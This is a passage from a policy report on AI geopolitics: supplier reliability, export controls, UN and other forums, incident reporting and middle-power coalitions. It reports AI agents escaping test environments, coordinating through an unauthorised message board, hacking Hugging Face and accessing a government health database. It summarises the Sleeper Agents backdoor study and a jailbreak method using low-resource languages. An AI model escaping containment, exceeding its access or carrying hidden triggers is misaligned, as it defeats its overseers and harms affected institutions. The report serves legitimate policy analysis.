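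A country cannot escape American rules simply by buying from a company outside the United States. Brookings notes that some of these rules cover chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology. In December 2024 Washington extended them to more foreign-made equipment sold to China. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had similar controls, but not South Korea, Singapore or Malaysia.

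For poor countries, the aid cuts of 2025 are better evidence, because the help they could expect on AI looks more like aid than like a Glasswing membership. President Trump froze most foreign aid on his first day back in office. In March his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the government was cancelling 83% of the programmes of USAID, the main American aid agency, and the agency closed that July. The cuts also ended most of the work of Power Africa, a programme begun in 2013 to expand access to electricity on the continent. Most recipients had done nothing to provoke the cuts, so keeping their side of a bargain would not have protected them.

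The best evidence in America's favour is how quickly it corrects some of its mistakes. It reversed its decisions on the H20, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and British testing, each within about three months. American companies could object in public, and journalists reported the disputes. But a hospital or power grid can suffer serious harm in three months, and most of the cancelled aid programmes did not come back.

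### The Chinese record on minerals and loans

In 2010 shipments of Chinese rare earths to Japan stopped for about two months after Japan arrested a Chinese trawler captain near disputed islands. Beijing denied ordering a ban. It has since used formal controls. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips, and in December 2024 it banned sales of both to the United States.

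China's controls have also hurt countries outside the dispute. In April 2025 Beijing answered American tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths, and the magnets made from them, to any country. Within two months, some car plants and parts makers in Europe and Japan had paused production. That October China announced rules much like the American ones on foreign-made equipment. They covered some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, and officials were to review sales for advanced chips case by case. Beijing suspended the October rules a month later in a truce with Washington, but did not repeal them.

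Chinese lending has been unsteady too. Researchers at Boston University estimate that Chinese lenders promised African borrowers about $28 billion in 2016 and less than $1 billion in 2022, before lending partly recovered. The lenders cut back out of caution rather than to coerce borrowers, because many earlier loans had gone bad. But a government that had planned to build power stations with Chinese loans still had to find the money elsewhere.

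China's mineral controls mostly followed political disputes, whereas several American reversals came from changes in domestic politics or sudden security worries. A small state may therefore find Beijing easier to predict, as long as it never offends Beijing and isn't affected by a larger country's quarrel with China, neither of which it can fully control.

### What a downloaded model protects against

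Open-weight models are China's best answer to doubts about its reliability, because nobody abroad can switch off a downloaded copy or raise its price. A ministry that runs the model on its own servers also does not have to send its citizens' data to a foreign company.

Later versions are less certain, because Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some leading models. Its reasons could be the same as Washington's, since a model that finds flaws in American software can find them in Chinese software too. Companies may also stop publishing models for commercial reasons. Alibaba, which has released many open models, did not release the parameters of Qwen3-Max in 2025.

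If Chinese companies stopped publishing open models and nobody replaced them, today's best open model would go from four months behind the leading models to about 16 months behind after a year. A translation service might work almost as well as before, but a cyber defence team would face attackers with much newer tools.

A government can also own a local copy of a model without knowing whether it contains hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The usual safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The experiment does not show that any Chinese model contains hidden behaviour of this kind, and an American model could contain it too.

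### Why a supplier may break a promise it meant to keep

A supplier gains by promising reliable access, because customers then buy more and accept its conditions. Once they depend on it, the supplier may gain more by withdrawing access, and customers who foresee this will not believe the promise. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem. It can arise even if the supplier is sincere when it makes the promise, because its interests may change later.

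Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer's future business and cooperation are worth 100 to a supplier, which could gain 20 in a crisis by cutting the customer off. In the first year, the customer could respond by moving half of that elsewhere. The supplier would lose 50 to gain 20, so it keeps its promise. Five years later, the customer's hospitals and banks run on the supplier's model, and the customer could move only a tenth. The supplier would then lose only 10 to gain 20, so it would benefit from breaking its promise.

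A customer that expects the supplier to break its promise will buy less from the start, so the supplier loses too. If breaking the promise carried an extra penalty of 15, the supplier would lose 25 in total, more than it could gain, so the promise would be believable again.

In the June episode, Anthropic made the offer and the US government stopped it. A company cannot guarantee an offer that its government may block, and the officials who order a cut-off do not bear most of the company's losses.

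A supplier also needs some power to withdraw access. Everyone would be safer, for example, if a developer could turn off a model that turned out to help people make biological weapons. A good remedy discourages suppliers from cutting off a partner for political advantage while still letting them do so in a real emergency.

### Licences, notice periods and sealed models

A multi-year licence would spare a data centre from seeking permission each year, when officials could attach new demands. American export licences normally last four years, but the Commerce Department can suspend or revoke them without notice. South Korea's chipmakers had open-ended permission to supply their Chinese factories and still ended up with yearly approvals. A longer licence would therefore help only if Washington also accepted limits on revoking it, such as paying compensation or accepting a ruling by arbitrators.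 The United States has not publicly agreed to such limits with any partner. The security risk is that a coup or a new alliance could put thousands of chips under a hostile government while the licence was still valid.

A notice period would give customers time to switch models. They had no warning in June, but with 90 days' notice a hospital could test another model and move its records. However, attackers could use those 90 days to exploit whatever fault had alarmed the supplier. An agreement could therefore allow immediate suspension in an emergency, provided it lasted no more than two weeks, came with written reasons and applied to users of every nationality. The fault in Fable 5 took 18 days to resolve, so a two-week limit would be hard to meet but not unrealistic.

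Washington has given notice before changing its chip rules. It allowed 120 days before ending the South Korean companies' open-ended permission, and 90 days for data centres affected by its November 2026 licensing rule. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly committed to giving similar notice for models.

A partner country would be better protected if it held a sealed model locally. The developer would send encrypted parameters to a data centre there, where special chips would unlock them only inside protected memory. Local officials could use the model but not copy it. This would give the country no protection if the chips needed daily permission from a company in California. Instead, the key could be split between the developer, the host and a third country so that any two could unlock the model. If the US government ordered the developer to stop, the other two could keep the current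 version running, but they would get no updates.

The main risk is theft of the model's parameters. In October 2025 researchers showed that an attack called TEE.fail, using less than $1,000 of equipment, could defeat protections of this kind on Intel and AMD processors and thereby undermine Nvidia's. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a host government would have. Sealed copies are therefore reasonable for a model one step behind the frontier, but hard to justify for one like Mythos 5.

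Companies already sell a limited version of this. Google offers its Gemini models on machines cut off from the internet, and its customers have included agencies in Singapore. No developer has publicly agreed to a split key that would let a foreign government keep using a model against Washington's orders, and American export law would probably forbid such an arrangement.

### Shared control of data centres

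Shared governance would give the host and the supplier seats on a data centre's board and require both to approve a shutdown or a change of customers. Neither could then misuse the site alone, but Washington could still refuse to license the next chips. Shared governance would also give more people inside access, and either side could block an urgent shutdown.

Uranium enrichment is a precedent for both the benefits and the dangers of developing sensitive technology jointly. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop enrichment together, and their company, Urenco, still operates. But in the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, stole centrifuge designs that Pakistan used in its nuclear weapons programme.

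Iran's experience shows that part-ownership does not guarantee supply. In the 1970s Iran bought an indirect 10% share in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, and lent about $1 billion for its plant. Iran's new government cancelled its purchases after the 1979 revolution. When Iran later asked for enriched uranium, France refused, and it never received any. Urenco's owners were allies that each had something to contribute, which probably mattered more than their board seats.

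The closest arrangement in AI is Stargate UAE, where the Emirati company G42 builds the data centres and OpenAI and Oracle operate them. But no publicly known term of the deal gives the UAE a veto over US government decisions.

### Stockpiles and mutual dependence

Stockpiles work well for minerals. After the 2010 dispute, Japan expanded its reserves and financed the Australian producer Lynas without needing anyone's permission, and it cut its dependence on Chinese rare earths from about 90% of imports to about 60%.

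Chips are harder to store because they go out of date. If each year's new chips offer 40% more computing for the same money, a stored chip is worth only about half as much after two years. Brookings recommends that middle powers jointly buy and maintain reserves of AI chips, and keep open-weight models as a fallback. Such a reserve could supply replacements for broken parts during a dispute, but it could not keep a country at the frontier. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing AI for robots, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. A reserve that size would be expensive and would tempt smugglers. Officials in Washington might also suspect its owner of preparing a secret training run, unless inspectors could count the chips.

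Mutual dependence discourages a supplier from cutting off a customer because the supplier would be harmed too. The clearest example is the United States and China, which each control something the other cannot easily do without. When Beijing suspended its rare-earth rules in November 2025, Washington suspended a rule that had extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

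Middle powers have similar assets, and control of a chokepoint is useful in nearly all of the Carnegie Endowment's scenarios. AI Frontiers proposes that Europe add to its assets by hosting the compute that American developers lack. The shortage is serious enough that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity.

Threats to use such assets can escalate, though, and they encourage the other side to find new suppliers. Brookings advises middle powers to make the dependence visible, so that everyone has a reason for restraint, rather than treat their positions as a way to apply pressure. No treaty guarantees that restraint, and Dutch machines and Korean memory did not prevent the June order.

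Americans' losses probably did more to end the order. It barred Anthropic's foreign engineers, and American customers lost access too because the company could not sort users by nationality. If developers learn to check nationality reliably, a later order could exclude only foreigners, and far fewer Americans would complain.

A country such as Malawi has no chokepoint and cannot afford a stockpile, but it can avoid building public services around a single model. Its engineers could keep data in standard formats, test a second supplier's model every few months and have an open-weight model ready on a local server. They would need training and modest hardware, but they would not need a promise from Washington or Beijing.

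## Where can states cooperate on AI risk without joining a bloc?

A government that wants to work on AI risk without choosing between Pax Silica and WAICO can already use several forums. The broadest are at the United Nations and include members of both blocs. None of these forums can order a developer to do anything, and the United States opposes giving them that power.

### The UN's Dialogue and scientific panel

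The UN General Assembly set up two bodies for AI in August 2025, in a resolution that passed without a vote. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to every member state. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI's abilities and risks. In September 2025, António Guterres said the two would help "connect science, policy and practice", according to a United Nations transcript.

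Delegations from 163 countries, including more than 60 ministers, attended the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. They did not negotiate an agreement. The meeting's main product is a summary by the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network reports that the co-chairs observed four areas of "emerging convergence", including that gaps in computing power, data and skills still decide which countries can develop and govern AI. The next Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027.

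Governments came to Geneva with different ideas of what the Dialogue is for. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, compares their statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI rules grounded in human rights law, while the statements of Türkiye, Japan, and the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights. Few delegations proposed where states should deal with AI's risks to peace and security. The scholars think universal access to AI is the theme most likely to produce commitments. Commitments on access would please developing states, but they could leave the Dialogue with little to do on safety.

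The scientific panel has been quicker to address dangerous AI systems. According to the Center on International Cooperation, a New York University institute, the panel published a brief in September 2026 on how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face. A ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta could read an account of the accident written by neither OpenAI nor a superpower. But the panel cannot demand a company's records, so it depends on what developers publish or volunteer.

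The panel also has no formal way to feed its findings into the Dialogue. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, led the safety discussions in Geneva. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), they ask for such a channel before May. They also want a trust fund, like the one that supports the UN's climate panel, to pay for delegates from poorer countries. Without the fund, a small state may be unable to send a delegate.

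### The AI summits

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, when the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Later hosts moved the emphasis towards investment and development, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in 2025.

In February 2026 India hosted the global AI summit, the first time a developing country had done so. More than 80 governments and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its New Delhi declaration. They could all accept it because it is voluntary and mostly about spreading AI's benefits.

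Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The summits have no permanent staff, so each host largely chooses the subject. Switzerland belongs to no military alliance and already houses much of the UN, so it could put testing and accidents back on the agenda without seeming to act for either superpower.

### The network of testing institutes

Several governments have institutes that test AI models for dangerous abilities. Ten members launched a network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 they dropped the word "safety" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American institute had already dropped the word from its own name.

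The network does the most technical work of all these forums and is the least open. Kenya was the only developing country in it when it launched. China is not a member and set up its own counterpart in 2025. A non-aligned state could still use the network's published methods, or send staff to train with Singapore's or Kenya's testers.

### The Finnish-Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Its signatories want developers to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability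 thresholds.

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission backed the call at its launch. They included the leaders of Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye, Bahrain and the UAE. By 25 September, 26 countries supported it, but the United States and China did not, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). India, Brazil, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea, France and Britain were also missing from the list at the launch.

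The mix of signatories to the call matters more than their number. Australia and Singapore helped to found Pax Silica, and Kazakhstan belongs to both blocs, yet all three asked for the same tests. But the call commits them to very little, because a leader can support "exploring" an institution without agreeing to fund it or let its inspectors in.

### How the forums compare

| Forum | Who belongs | What it decides | Output so far | United States | China |
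|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Nothing binding | Co-chairs' summary | Opposes UN governance of AI | Supports a UN role |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Its own findings | First assessment and short briefs | Voted against appointing the members | Two Chinese members |
| AI summits | Governments and companies the host invites | Voluntary declarations | Declarations and company pledges | Signed in 2023 and 2026, refused in 2025 | Signed in all three years |
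| Network of testing institutes | Ten founding members | Shared testing methods | Joint tests of models | Member | Not a member |
| Finnish-Norwegian call | Any leader who signs | Nothing yet | One statement | Had not signed by 25 September | Had not signed by 25 September |

### Why Washington opposes UN rules on AI

The United States used to support UN work on AI. In March 2024 it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, with China among more than 120 co-sponsors. Under President Trump it openly opposes that work. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to bring AI under central control.

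The General Assembly approved the scientific panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate said that the panel exceeded the UN's authority and expertise, although two of the panel's 40 experts are American.

In June Jacob Helberg offered an economic reason. He wants countries to pursue "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies, and he defined the term as the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). President Trump added a strategic reason in September. He was reluctant to adopt new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, The Straits Times reported.

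On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked governments for safeguards. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause development or "constrain it with new global governance structure", according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). Russia's delegate came close to the American position. Xinhua reported that he wanted each state to decide its own controls and any international dialogue to be based on consensus.

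There are good practical reasons to doubt the UN. Its members take months to agree on a text, while developers release new models every few weeks. Many members would also like rules that help them control speech. But neither the Dialogue nor the panel can control anyone's AI, so by opposing them Washington has mainly given up influence over what they discuss. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, points out that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasts even with Xi Jinping's position.

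China says it is open to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Beijing risks little by making that offer as long as the United States blocks any strong oversight body, and nobody has yet asked China to let UN inspectors into a data centre.

Washington is more willing to deal with Beijing directly. At their September summit, the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). As of 17 November, however, neither government had publicly explained who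 would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The channel includes no other country, so if an American model caused an accident that spread abroad, Beijing might hear of it before US allies such as Australia did.

### What American allies can do without Washington

America's allies don't need its permission to support the panel, and the vote in February showed that the General Assembly can act even when the United States votes no. The allies can also regulate what companies sell in their own markets. EU law already requires developers of the most capable models to test them and report serious incidents.

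Allied institutes can also test any open-weight model. When the White House temporarily asked American developers to keep new models from British testers, the testers could still download the best Chinese ones. An American ally may therefore know more about the dangers of a Chinese model than those of an American one.

Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, has promised to make the control of AI central to its programme and seek a single set of global standards, Borenstein and Peltz report. The G20 includes China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. It works by consensus, so the United States could block a strong text, but in November 2025 other members adopted a declaration in Johannesburg despite a US boycott of the meeting. France also brought India, Brazil, Kenya, Egypt and South Korea into this year's G7 discussions, which included AI incident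 sharing, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

The treaty against anti-personnel mines shows how much allies can achieve without the great powers. Canada led the negotiations in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China, and more than 160 states joined. The United States stayed out but largely avoided using such mines for decades. The treaty has weakened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, as Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have left it.

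AI is a harder case than landmines because Canada could destroy its own mines but has no frontier models to restrain. Allies can set conditions for a finished American model, but they cannot inspect its training or test it in secret before release unless the developer and Washington agree.

### Military AI

The General Assembly kept military AI out of the mandates of the Dialogue and the panel, so governments discuss it elsewhere. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it promise to review new weapons under the law of war, test them, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, including Singapore, Türkiye, Morocco, Malawi and Liberia, but China, India, Brazil, Indonesia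 and South Africa had not.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both supported a general call to action. In Seoul the next year, with Kenya and Singapore among the co-hosts, 61 states endorsed a more detailed plan, but China did not. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in Spain, signed its declaration. South Korea, Canada and Ukraine were among them, but the United States and China refused.

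Many developing states would prefer a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human input. Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone have each hosted regional conferences on the subject. The official talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and any one government can block an agreement there.

No state can veto a General Assembly resolution, but these resolutions are not binding. In November 2023, 164 states, including the United States, voted in committee for the first resolution on autonomous weapons. India and Russia voted against it, and China, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the UAE abstained. Two years later, 156 states voted for a similar text, while the United States and Russia voted against it.

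These votes show wide support for limits, but mostly among states that do not make the weapons. Türkiye, which exports armed drones, abstained in 2023, and India, which is building its own, voted no. A treaty without them would not bind two middle powers whose weapons other countries buy or may soon buy.

Crisis communication is easier to agree on. The September summit also produced a promise to sign an understanding on contact between the American and Chinese armed forces, according to Wu. India and Pakistan could make a similar arrangement for accidents involving military AI without joining anyone's declaration.

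### Sharing reports of accidents

Non-aligned states could reduce AI risk in three ways without taking a position on chips or alliances. The easiest to start is a shared system for reporting accidents and near misses.

Aviation shows why reports of near misses should be shared. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake and barely missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached other airlines. In 1976 the United States opened a confidential reporting system, run by NASA rather than the regulator so that pilots would trust it. Flying has become far safer since, though better aircraft and training also account for much of the improvement.

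A comparable failure of communication has already occurred with AI. The Center on International Cooperation reports that in September 2026 Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. According to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, the breach happened in June, but the government didn't learn of it until September. Other governments with similar databases also went without a warning during those months.

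Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault in a widely used model has a 5% chance of appearing in any one country in a given month. A country watching alone would wait 20 months on average to see it. If 20 countries pool their reports, the chance that at least one sees it in a given month is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and the average wait falls to about 1.6 months. This assumes that someone recognises the fault and reports it.

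A shared system for reporting AI incidents would need a common form, a small permanent staff and a host trusted by members of both blocs. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, published such a form in 2025. California and the EU require some developers to report serious incidents, but the governments of countries such as Kenya and Indonesia do not automatically receive those reports.

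Companies will fear lawsuits and embarrassment, and a full description of an unrepaired fault would help attackers. The office could therefore send technical details only to the people who must fix it and publish an anonymous summary later. It could also forward urgent reports to both Washington and Beijing, which would give third countries a way into the private channel between the two capitals.

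Governments have already accepted a duty to notify each other of nuclear accidents. In April 1986, Swedish nuclear workers detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union admitted the accident. By September, governments had negotiated a convention on early notification of such accidents, and the United States and the Soviet Union both signed it.

### Testing models in local languages

Much of the early work on making models refuse dangerous requests was in English. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 also refused such requests in other languages. They translated 520 harmful requests, sent them to the model and translated the answers back. GPT-4 gave harmful help with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, 53% in Zulu, and 79% when an attacker could try several languages that are rare online. Developers have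 improved their models since, but the UN panel found this year that models can be less safe in many languages, which suggests that the problem persists.

This weakness endangers English speakers too. Anyone with a translation program can send a request in Zulu.

Singapore led the testing network's largest exercise on languages in 2025. Testers from its members, including Kenya, gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, among them Swahili, Malay, Telugu and Farsi. The models' safeguards were generally somewhat weaker in languages other than English. The testers also found that an AI program could not reliably grade the answers by itself, so the work needs native speakers.

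A country would therefore need translators, a few engineers and a large enough set of prompts. If a model wrongly answers 1% of harmful requests in English and 5% in Swahili, testing 100 prompts in each language would produce about one failure in English and five in Swahili, a difference that could easily be luck. With 1,000 prompts in each, there would be about 10 failures in English and 50 in Swahili, a difference too large to be luck.

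Non-aligned testers could give the same prompts to American and Chinese models, so neither government could easily call the results an attack on its side. The testers need nobody's permission to test open-weight models. They can test closed models through an ordinary paid account, but would need the developer's help to look for more dangerous abilities.

At the New Delhi summit, several leading developers pledged to strengthen testing across languages and cultures. A government could ask them to fix the faults its testers find. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay suggest that a few countries run regulatory trials together, as financial regulators do when they test a new product in several countries at once. Indonesia and Malaysia, whose languages are similar, could begin by testing with a shared set of prompts.

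### Hosting talks between American and Chinese experts

The US–China AI dialogue is official and depends on the rest of the two countries' relationship. Its first session under the current arrangements took place within trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt it. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue for regular contact before an emergency.

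Unofficial talks can continue when official ones stop. In April 2025, Singapore brought together more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries, including people from leading American and Chinese institutions. They agreed on a list of priorities for safety research, known as the Singapore Consensus. That same month, the United States and China were raising tariffs on each other's goods above 100%.

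The best evidence that such meetings can help comes from the Cold War. In 1976 Sweden, which belonged to neither alliance, persuaded the disarmament conference in Geneva to set up a group of seismologists from East and West. They worked out how to tell a nuclear test from an earthquake, and ran worldwide trials of sharing seismic data. Their methods became the basis for the monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, but the network has detected every nuclear test North Korea has announced.

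A state that hosts expert meetings needs to give visas to both sides quickly, keep what people say confidential and invite experts whose governments listen to them. The meetings cost little compared with a data centre. The host needs to choose topics carefully, because export controls can cover technical information as well as chips, and a session on improving models could break the law. It would be safer and more useful to discuss how to detect a large training run, or what should trigger an alert on the new channel.

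Singapore and Switzerland are obvious hosts for talks on AI risk. Kazakhstan could also host them. It has hosted difficult talks on Iran's nuclear programme and Syria, and its membership of both blocs would be an advantage.

### Do these forums produce only talk?

The sceptics have plenty of evidence. Three years after Bletchley, no global agreement limits frontier AI, and support for the declarations on military AI has fallen as they have become more specific. Even people who want strong rules are impatient. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against that race, welcomed the leaders' September appeals but said that the situation required practical solutions.

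Meetings also take time from the few officials who understand AI. A foreign ministry with two such officials cannot send them to Geneva, New York, New Delhi and Bridgetown in one year and still have them write a national policy.

But some of the talk has changed behaviour. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish by the next summit how they would handle severe risks. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first such policies in February 2025, the month of that summit. They might have done so anyway, and no government could punish a company for a weak policy or for loosening it later. Still, a public promise with a deadline seems to have worked better than a general statement of concern.

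The seismologists who first met at Sweden's suggestion spent 20 years on what looked like talk, as the UN Dialogue does now, and produced a working network for detecting nuclear tests. They had a narrow question, their own data and repeated trials, none of which the Dialogue has yet. Governments could give it all three before May 2027 by asking the scientific panel to compare accident reports from a dozen volunteer countries and present the results in New York. That would take a few analysts and a shared reporting form, and neither superpower would need to approve it.

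## Could middle powers form a group of their own?

The UN panel and the testing institutes can spread information about AI risk, but they cannot give a government chips, models or much bargaining power. Several writers think middle powers could gain these by forming a lasting group. The idea drew attention in January 2026, when Mark Carney told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the American-led order had ruptured. *Conscious Uncoupling* (Mackenzie and Sahay, 2026) recounts his argument that the most powerful states now use economic ties "as a weapon of coercion", so middle powers should act together or others will make decisions at their expense.

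Most of the AI proposals would have members build, buy or test AI together. One would have them use their combined trade to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence.

### Building and buying together

Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which members share only what none of them could afford alone, including large training runs, computing centres, testing and energy supply. Each country's companies and ministries would build their own applications on this base. Europe, Japan and South Korea would start with a joint project based on Japan's Noetra robotics programme.

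The group would focus on hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and defence, where buyers care who controls a system as well as what it costs. It could hardly compete with China on price, since China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

Public purchasing would provide much of the money. Under the plan, governments would commit a fixed share of their spending in certain categories for several years and open their tenders to one another's companies. A company with a firm order can borrow against it and start building. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so committing 1% of that would provide €20 billion a year.

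Countries that contribute money, technology, energy, data or orders would get matching rights to the shared equipment and inventions. Major decisions would need a supermajority, so no single member could block them. Members could still work with American and Chinese companies, but could not give those companies shared assets.

Brookings draws these rules from one European success and one failure. Airbus had its own balance sheet, responsibility for delivering aircraft, and airlines that placed binding orders. Gaia-X, a project for a European cloud, had a standards association and little capital, and it never produced a rival to the American cloud companies.

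The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that mid-sized economies could combine their computing power to build competitive frontier models. But the United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power. Forethought advises middle powers not to develop frontier AI, because catching up with the United States seems so hard. A joint frontier project would also add another developer to the race, though its members might agree on stricter safeguards than a private company would choose.

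A cheaper option is to get better at using other countries' AI. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that this is the one race middle powers could lead. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* makes a similar case for Britain and Canada, and calls for them to share expertise, money and standards. Using AI better would probably bring benefits sooner than building a joint model, but it would not protect either country from another cut-off like the one in June.

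### Small coalitions with complementary strengths

In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, a post for Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, Liu (2026) prefers several small groups to one large one. Members of each group would make different parts of the same product. Each would need the others, so none could safely cut the rest off. Liu calls this "balanced interdependence".

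Her example is photonics, which uses light to move data between chips. Soitec of France makes the base material, Tower Semiconductor of Israel processes the wafers, and Lumentum of the United States and Sivers of Sweden supply lasers.

The example shows that useful combinations already exist, but it is less clear what governments would add. These companies trade for profit, and none of the four countries has promised to defend the others' access to chips. The United States is one of the four, so Washington would have a say in this chain.

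Liu also describes how such ties can fail. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, even though the two countries depended on each other and were both close American allies. South Korea responded by developing its own supplies, which left it less dependent on Japan.

### What Britain could organise

Britain is an obvious candidate to bring such a group together. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do it.

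Britain's main asset is the AI Security Institute. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work on AI security with countries such as France, Germany and Canada. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), many governments became interested after the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. But the institute has no legal power to demand a model. It relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily, and in September they briefly stopped at the White House's request.

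Britain's other opportunity is its G20 presidency. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain could use it to seek global safeguards against losing control of AI, but only with the support of the United States and China. Britain could organise joint testing of open-weight models without their support.

Capri wants something more permanent, modelled on CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. A treaty would commit members to sharing funding, equipment and oversight. He would build the group around European countries, with Australia, Canada and Japan, and have it work closely with Silicon Valley companies. CERN is an encouraging precedent for sharing costs, but foreign governments rarely stop its members from buying the equipment they need, as they might with an AI group.

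### The Vassal's Wager

The proposal to stop superintelligence starts from a bleaker view of what middle powers can do alone. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* assumes that AI will eventually automate the research that improves AI. The country with the best systems would then improve them fastest, so its lead would grow until it could overpower everyone else.

A middle power in that situation might make what the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", backing one superpower in the hope that it wins the race and then respects its ally's sovereignty.

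The bet can succeed only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a devastating war with its rival. To take invented numbers, if the chances of these were 60%, 70% and 80%, each assuming the earlier steps had gone well, the chance of all three would be about 34%. The paper's main objection is that the ally would have no way to resist a patron that broke its promises, and this would hold even if all three steps were certain to succeed.

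Aligning with a superpower can bring better results than this while a middle power still has something to trade. Chatham House calls the United Arab Emirates "a valued partner, not a vassal state", because its money, energy and location brought concessions from Washington. Supporters of the treaty could reply that a country with superintelligence would no longer need Emirati money.

Forethought suggests that middle powers first protect their position by building factories, robots and power supplies that advanced AI will need, and by keeping any nuclear deterrent secure. They would then try to ensure that an American superintelligence would refuse to crush them. They would need to keep their bargaining power until such a system existed, and someone would need to check that its developers had kept their promise to make it refuse.

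The argument for the treaty therefore depends heavily on whether a lead in AI keeps growing. So far, rivals have followed the best American models within months. If progress levels off, aligning with a superpower is a more ordinary risk, much like relying on an ally for defence.

### How the treaty would start

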